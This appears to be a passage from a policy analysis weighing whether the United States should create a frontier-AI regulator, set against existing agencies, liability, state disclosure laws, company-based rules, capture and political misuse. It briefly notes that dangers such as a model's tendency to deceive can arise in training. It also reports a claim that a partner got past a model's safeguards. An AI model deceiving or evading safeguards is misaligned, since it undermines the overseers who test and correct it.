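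The cases also suggest that legislators should not leave standards until last. The EU had a detailed law, large fines and a familiar procedure, yet it had to postpone the high-risk rules because the standards were not ready. The United States has a threshold for hacking ability but keeps it secret. New York published a clear formula but did not set the threshold at which the result would have consequences. China set numerical standards, which made mass testing possible, though companies still had to guess at officials' unwritten expectations.

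New York waited for complaints, which worked poorly because most people cannot tell when an AI system has treated them badly. A regulator therefore needs inspectors who look for violations and a way to identify which companies the law covers. Requiring employers to state publicly whether they used a covered tool would have been a small change that helped the city a good deal. The same requirement would be useful for frontier models that companies use only internally.

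None of this shows whether certification reduces the risk of a catastrophe. New York's audits measure bias across thousands of hiring decisions, and China's tests check for unacceptable answers common enough to appear in a sample of 1,000. Officials would learn little from either method about a model's one-in-a-million chance of helping someone cause an epidemic. The American review does test for a dangerous ability, but only hacking, and its results are classified.

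None of these places has had a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence too. One might have been unlikely anyway, and there is no similar group of untested frontier models for comparison.

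## Would a new regulator do better than existing agencies, courts or disclosure rules?

The United States already has ways to deal with dangerous AI. The FDA reviews AI in medical devices, injured people can sue, and three states make large developers publish how they manage risk. Opponents of a new agency would rely on these methods and strengthen them where necessary.

### Agencies that already regulate uses of AI

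Shortly after Sam Altman asked the Senate for AI licences in 2023, the free-market R Street Institute published a reply, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. It points out that no American agency has ever regulated the whole of a general-purpose technology such as computers, software or household electronics. The country has relied instead on courts, consumer protection law, competition and rules for particular uses.

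R Street argues that a new agency makes sense only if it brings together expertise that others lack. Engineers across industries share some knowledge of how AI works, but deciding whether to allow a particular use requires knowledge of that industry. An official who understands air traffic control gains little from working beside one who understands mortgages. It also warns that an agency in charge of every use would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy. Dozens of existing agencies already have the relevant knowledge, and some, including NHTSA and the FDA, can order recalls.

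The argument for relying on existing agencies is convincing for a driverless car or a program that reads X-rays, because the agency in charge knows what harms to look for and can compare the software with a human doing the same job. But general-purpose products can be certified too. The FCC requires certification of every Wi-Fi router's transmitter, which it can do because it checks for radio interference and ignores what people do online. Most of the 2026 proposals are similarly narrow. Anthropic's framework, for example, covers four dangers and leaves mortgages to the banking regulators.

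Those four dangers aren't specific to one industry. A chatbot that can help design a pathogen is not a medical device, so the FDA has no obvious authority over it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training. A hospital that buys the model can't detect them, so rules on how the hospital uses it come too late.

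Agencies also leave gaps within their own fields. In April 2026 the three federal banking regulators updated their guidance on the risks of banks' models. Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance set no enforceable standards and did not cover generative AI or AI agents. The regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use both.

Regulating uses of AI is not always the lighter option either. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

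### Suing after the harm

AI developers already have a general duty under American law to take reasonable care. In a typical negligence case, the injured person must show that the developer was careless and that this caused the injury. Supporters of liability point out that no official has to predict which models are dangerous. A company that expects to pay $10 million in damages has a reason to spend up to $10 million preventing the harm, and it knows its own product best. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal records.

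This works reasonably well when an AI agent deletes a customer's files or a chatbot defames someone. It works badly when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster:

- Expected harm to everyone: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- Expected loss to the company: 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million

Society would gain from spending up to $1 billion to remove the risk, but liability gives the company a reason to spend no more than $20 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap only as far as insurers were willing to cover the loss.

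Causation is also hard to prove. If a terrorist used a chatbot, textbooks and help from a friend trained in biology, the victims would have to show that the attack would not have succeeded without the chatbot. Hong and colleagues ran a controlled trial with 153 volunteers and could not settle a similar question.

California's SB 1047 would have let the state sue careless developers, but the governor vetoed it. Later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the successor law, SB 53, lost liability provisions before it passed. The SAFE AI Act would bring liability back at the federal level.

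### Publishing safety plans and incidents

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which in California means harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage, according to The New Republic. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The table shows where the laws differ, based on a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum. A dash means the comparison mentions no such duty.

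| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Anonymous internal channel for employees' warnings | Yes | — | Yes |
| Up-to-date filings on who owns the company | — | Yes | Yes |

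The main argument for disclosure laws is that they produce evidence officials can use to write better rules later. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment review of SB 53 by Ziosi (2026) and 12 co-authors, explains that companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. AEI favours transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The approach is also popular with legislators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

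R Street was also sceptical of disclosure, noting that nutrition labels barely change what shoppers buy. The comparison is weak because the main readers of a safety framework are journalists, researchers and officials, who have more time to study it than shoppers have to read labels.

A more serious problem is that the public sees only what the company chooses to report. The EU has an incident-reporting duty too, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of shared code. The institute thinks this may be partly because it is unclear what the duty covers. Officials cannot follow up incidents they don't know about, but outside audits, which Illinois requires, would catch some omissions.

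Disclosure laws also don't stop a company from honestly reporting a serious risk and releasing the model anyway. Ziosi and co-authors call SB 53 a first step. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies at the frontier. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

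They chose a spending threshold because computing thresholds are hard to maintain. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that generates intermediate reasoning before it answers. It beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, yet its training almost certainly used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The operations are also difficult to count, because a legislature would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. Two states could decide differently, so the same model could be covered in one and not the other. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because a company could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

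Some dangers come from how an AI company is run rather than from a particular model. A company might let a spy steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff or quietly abolish its safety committee. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where mismanagement can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a pill already on sale seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

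A company-based law could also avoid disputes over when an updated model counts as a new one. The developer would report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in any of its models, and separately before any decision likely to add serious risk.

The proposal is weakest when dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, because it exempts companies that spend less than a set limit. A company spending $50 million would be exempt even if its model could help make a pathogen, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer to this. They are more confident that the rules could cover companies that split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, since banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked firms as one.

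They don't specify what a covered company must do, which could be anything from publishing reports to accepting inspections like those at nuclear plants. Ball has since filled in some of the detail. His *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argued that Trump's voluntary testing programme had become an involuntary licensing regime. According to SmarterX, his alternative is for government-certified auditors to check each company against its own published safety framework.

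### Would the largest companies capture the regulator?

R Street expects an AI regulator to serve the interests of the companies it regulates. The companies that help write the first rules would gain from making compliance expensive, because smaller rivals could not afford it.

The leading companies are helping to write the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that OpenAI published a full federal framework on 2 June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic published its own framework that month, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The experts also come from a small circle. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its authors had joined Anthropic, another had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and Ball, an adviser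 on the review, had joined OpenAI.

Supporters of a regulator reply that the proposals exempt small companies from the most expensive duties. This addresses the risk that rules will be too expensive for smaller rivals, but not the risk that they will be too weak to constrain the leading companies. Weak rules seem the greater risk, because Anthropic's 2026 draft bill would have let evaluators certify themselves.

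Companies can also weaken a law that creates no regulator, as Winshell found when technology firms lobbied over SB 53, so industry influence is a reason to distrust a company's draft of any AI law. An agency carries an added risk because its staff would deal with the same five to ten American companies for years. Congress could reduce that risk by funding the agency directly, requiring it to publish its findings and making officials wait before they join a company they have overseen.

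### Cost and delay

R Street also complains that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an audit could be obsolete before anyone finished it. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the Trump administration responded to a similar worry by cutting its planned review of frontier models' hacking abilities from 90 days to 30, after industry leaders said the longer review would slow them down in competing with China.

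If a model leads the field for four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of that time and a 90-day review three-quarters. Customers also lose when they can't use a model. After the government cut off Fable 5, security experts complained in an open letter that defenders could no longer use the best models to find and fix flaws, according to the digital rights group EFF.

The best figures on delay come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, though the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only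 ten months and officials could not yet enforce them.

These delays never kept Britain from the top-ranked model, and they kept the EU from it only once, for 71 days in 2024. That delay affected only the web version of Claude 3 Opus, since software developers had access from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either place.

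Strict technology law has therefore caused shorter delays in Europe than critics often suggest. But neither the EU nor Britain requires a licence for a frontier model, so the figures are weak evidence of how long an American regulator would take. That would depend largely on whether the regulator began testing during training, as Amodei proposed in 2023, or waited for a finished model.

### Models from abroad and models anyone can download

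Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary of energy, doubts that any one country can control the development of AI. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, for which inspectors can look for enrichment plants and count uranium. A data centre training a language model looks like one forecasting the weather. The methods are public, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. Banks submit to supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its weights. Koonin also expects countries to abandon any treaty that reduces their military or economic power.

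He overstates how easy it would be to escape regulation. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented computers, but according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and few companies can build them. A company that moved abroad would still have to follow rules on what it sells to Americans, just as foreign carmakers must meet American safety standards.

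Koonin is right about foreign models with published weights. An American regulator could test them and warn people, but could not recall them. At most, it could give defenders time to prepare by holding back dangerous American models. If a foreign developer matches such a model eight months later, defenders gain up to eight months. That time is more useful against hacking, because software companies can repair flaws in weeks, than against a new pathogen, because vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer.

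Despite these doubts, Koonin wants oversight. He would make companies operating in the United States keep detailed records of their models' abilities, test results and incidents, and open those records to a government body. He likes the idea of supervisors who, like bank examiners, can demand fixes before a problem becomes a crisis. But he opposes requiring approval before release, and thinks that slowing only Western developers would let less accountable ones take the lead. He would put more effort into protecting critical infrastructure and into narrow international agreements, such as one against AI built to design biological weapons.

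### Blocking models for political reasons

In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time it had done this to an American company. EFF called the sanctions unconstitutional retaliation, and a court issued a preliminary injunction against them. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June.

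It is unclear whether those controls were also political. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed the danger, and the government left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, though Anthropic said it could find the same flaws. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

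The government had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public comment. He doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered such access.

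R Street warned that any future administration could now use the same tool against any company it disliked. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of AI regulation, predicted that unexplained orders would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that limits on the government are just as urgent as limits on companies.

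Supporters of a regulator draw the opposite lesson from the same events. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a proper law, the government will keep resorting to export controls and supply-chain labels. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Their argument is stronger, because rejecting a new regulator would leave the president's existing powers in place. But a statute would not remove those powers either. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls on models, the statute would give the president a second way to shut one down.

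The design of the agency matters too. All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter. The White House would have less control over an independent commission, provided the courts let Congress protect its members from dismissal.

Free-speech law suggests a stronger safeguard than the equal treatment and fast judicial review that Anthropic proposed. In encryption cases in the 1990s, courts accepted that software code can be protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights are speech too, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court and prove their case if they wanted to keep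 a film off the screen. ARI's 72-hour emergency order works in much the same way. However, a judge might have only days to weigh technical evidence on which experts disagree.

### Which alternatives can work alongside a regulator?

Disclosure laws are compatible with a regulator, which would need the frameworks and incident reports they require. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that developers can meet some duties in California, New York and Illinois by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. Disclosure laws and a regulator would conflict only if Congress overrode the state laws with something weaker.

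Existing agencies can also keep their work. A new regulator could test whether a model gives help with hacking or pathogens, while the FDA checked the diagnostic software that a hospital supplier built on it. The regulator could lend technical staff to agencies that lack them, as Ryan Calo suggested in 2014. Company-based regulation is also compatible with a new regulator, because it mainly determines whom the law covers. Anthropic's framework and the July FRONTIER Act already use both a computing threshold and company size.

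A new regulator can work alongside liability law unless certification gives a company immunity from lawsuits. Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether AI regulation should replace ordinary liability or use it. Under American law, a carmaker that meets every federal safety standard can still be sued. The same rule for AI would give developers a reason to look for dangers that the official tests miss.

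The real rivals to these proposals are positions that reject a new regulator or its main power. R Street opposes creating a new agency, and in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) it still preferred rules that apply to every industry. Koonin would accept a supervisor with access to companies' records, but not one that must approve models before release.
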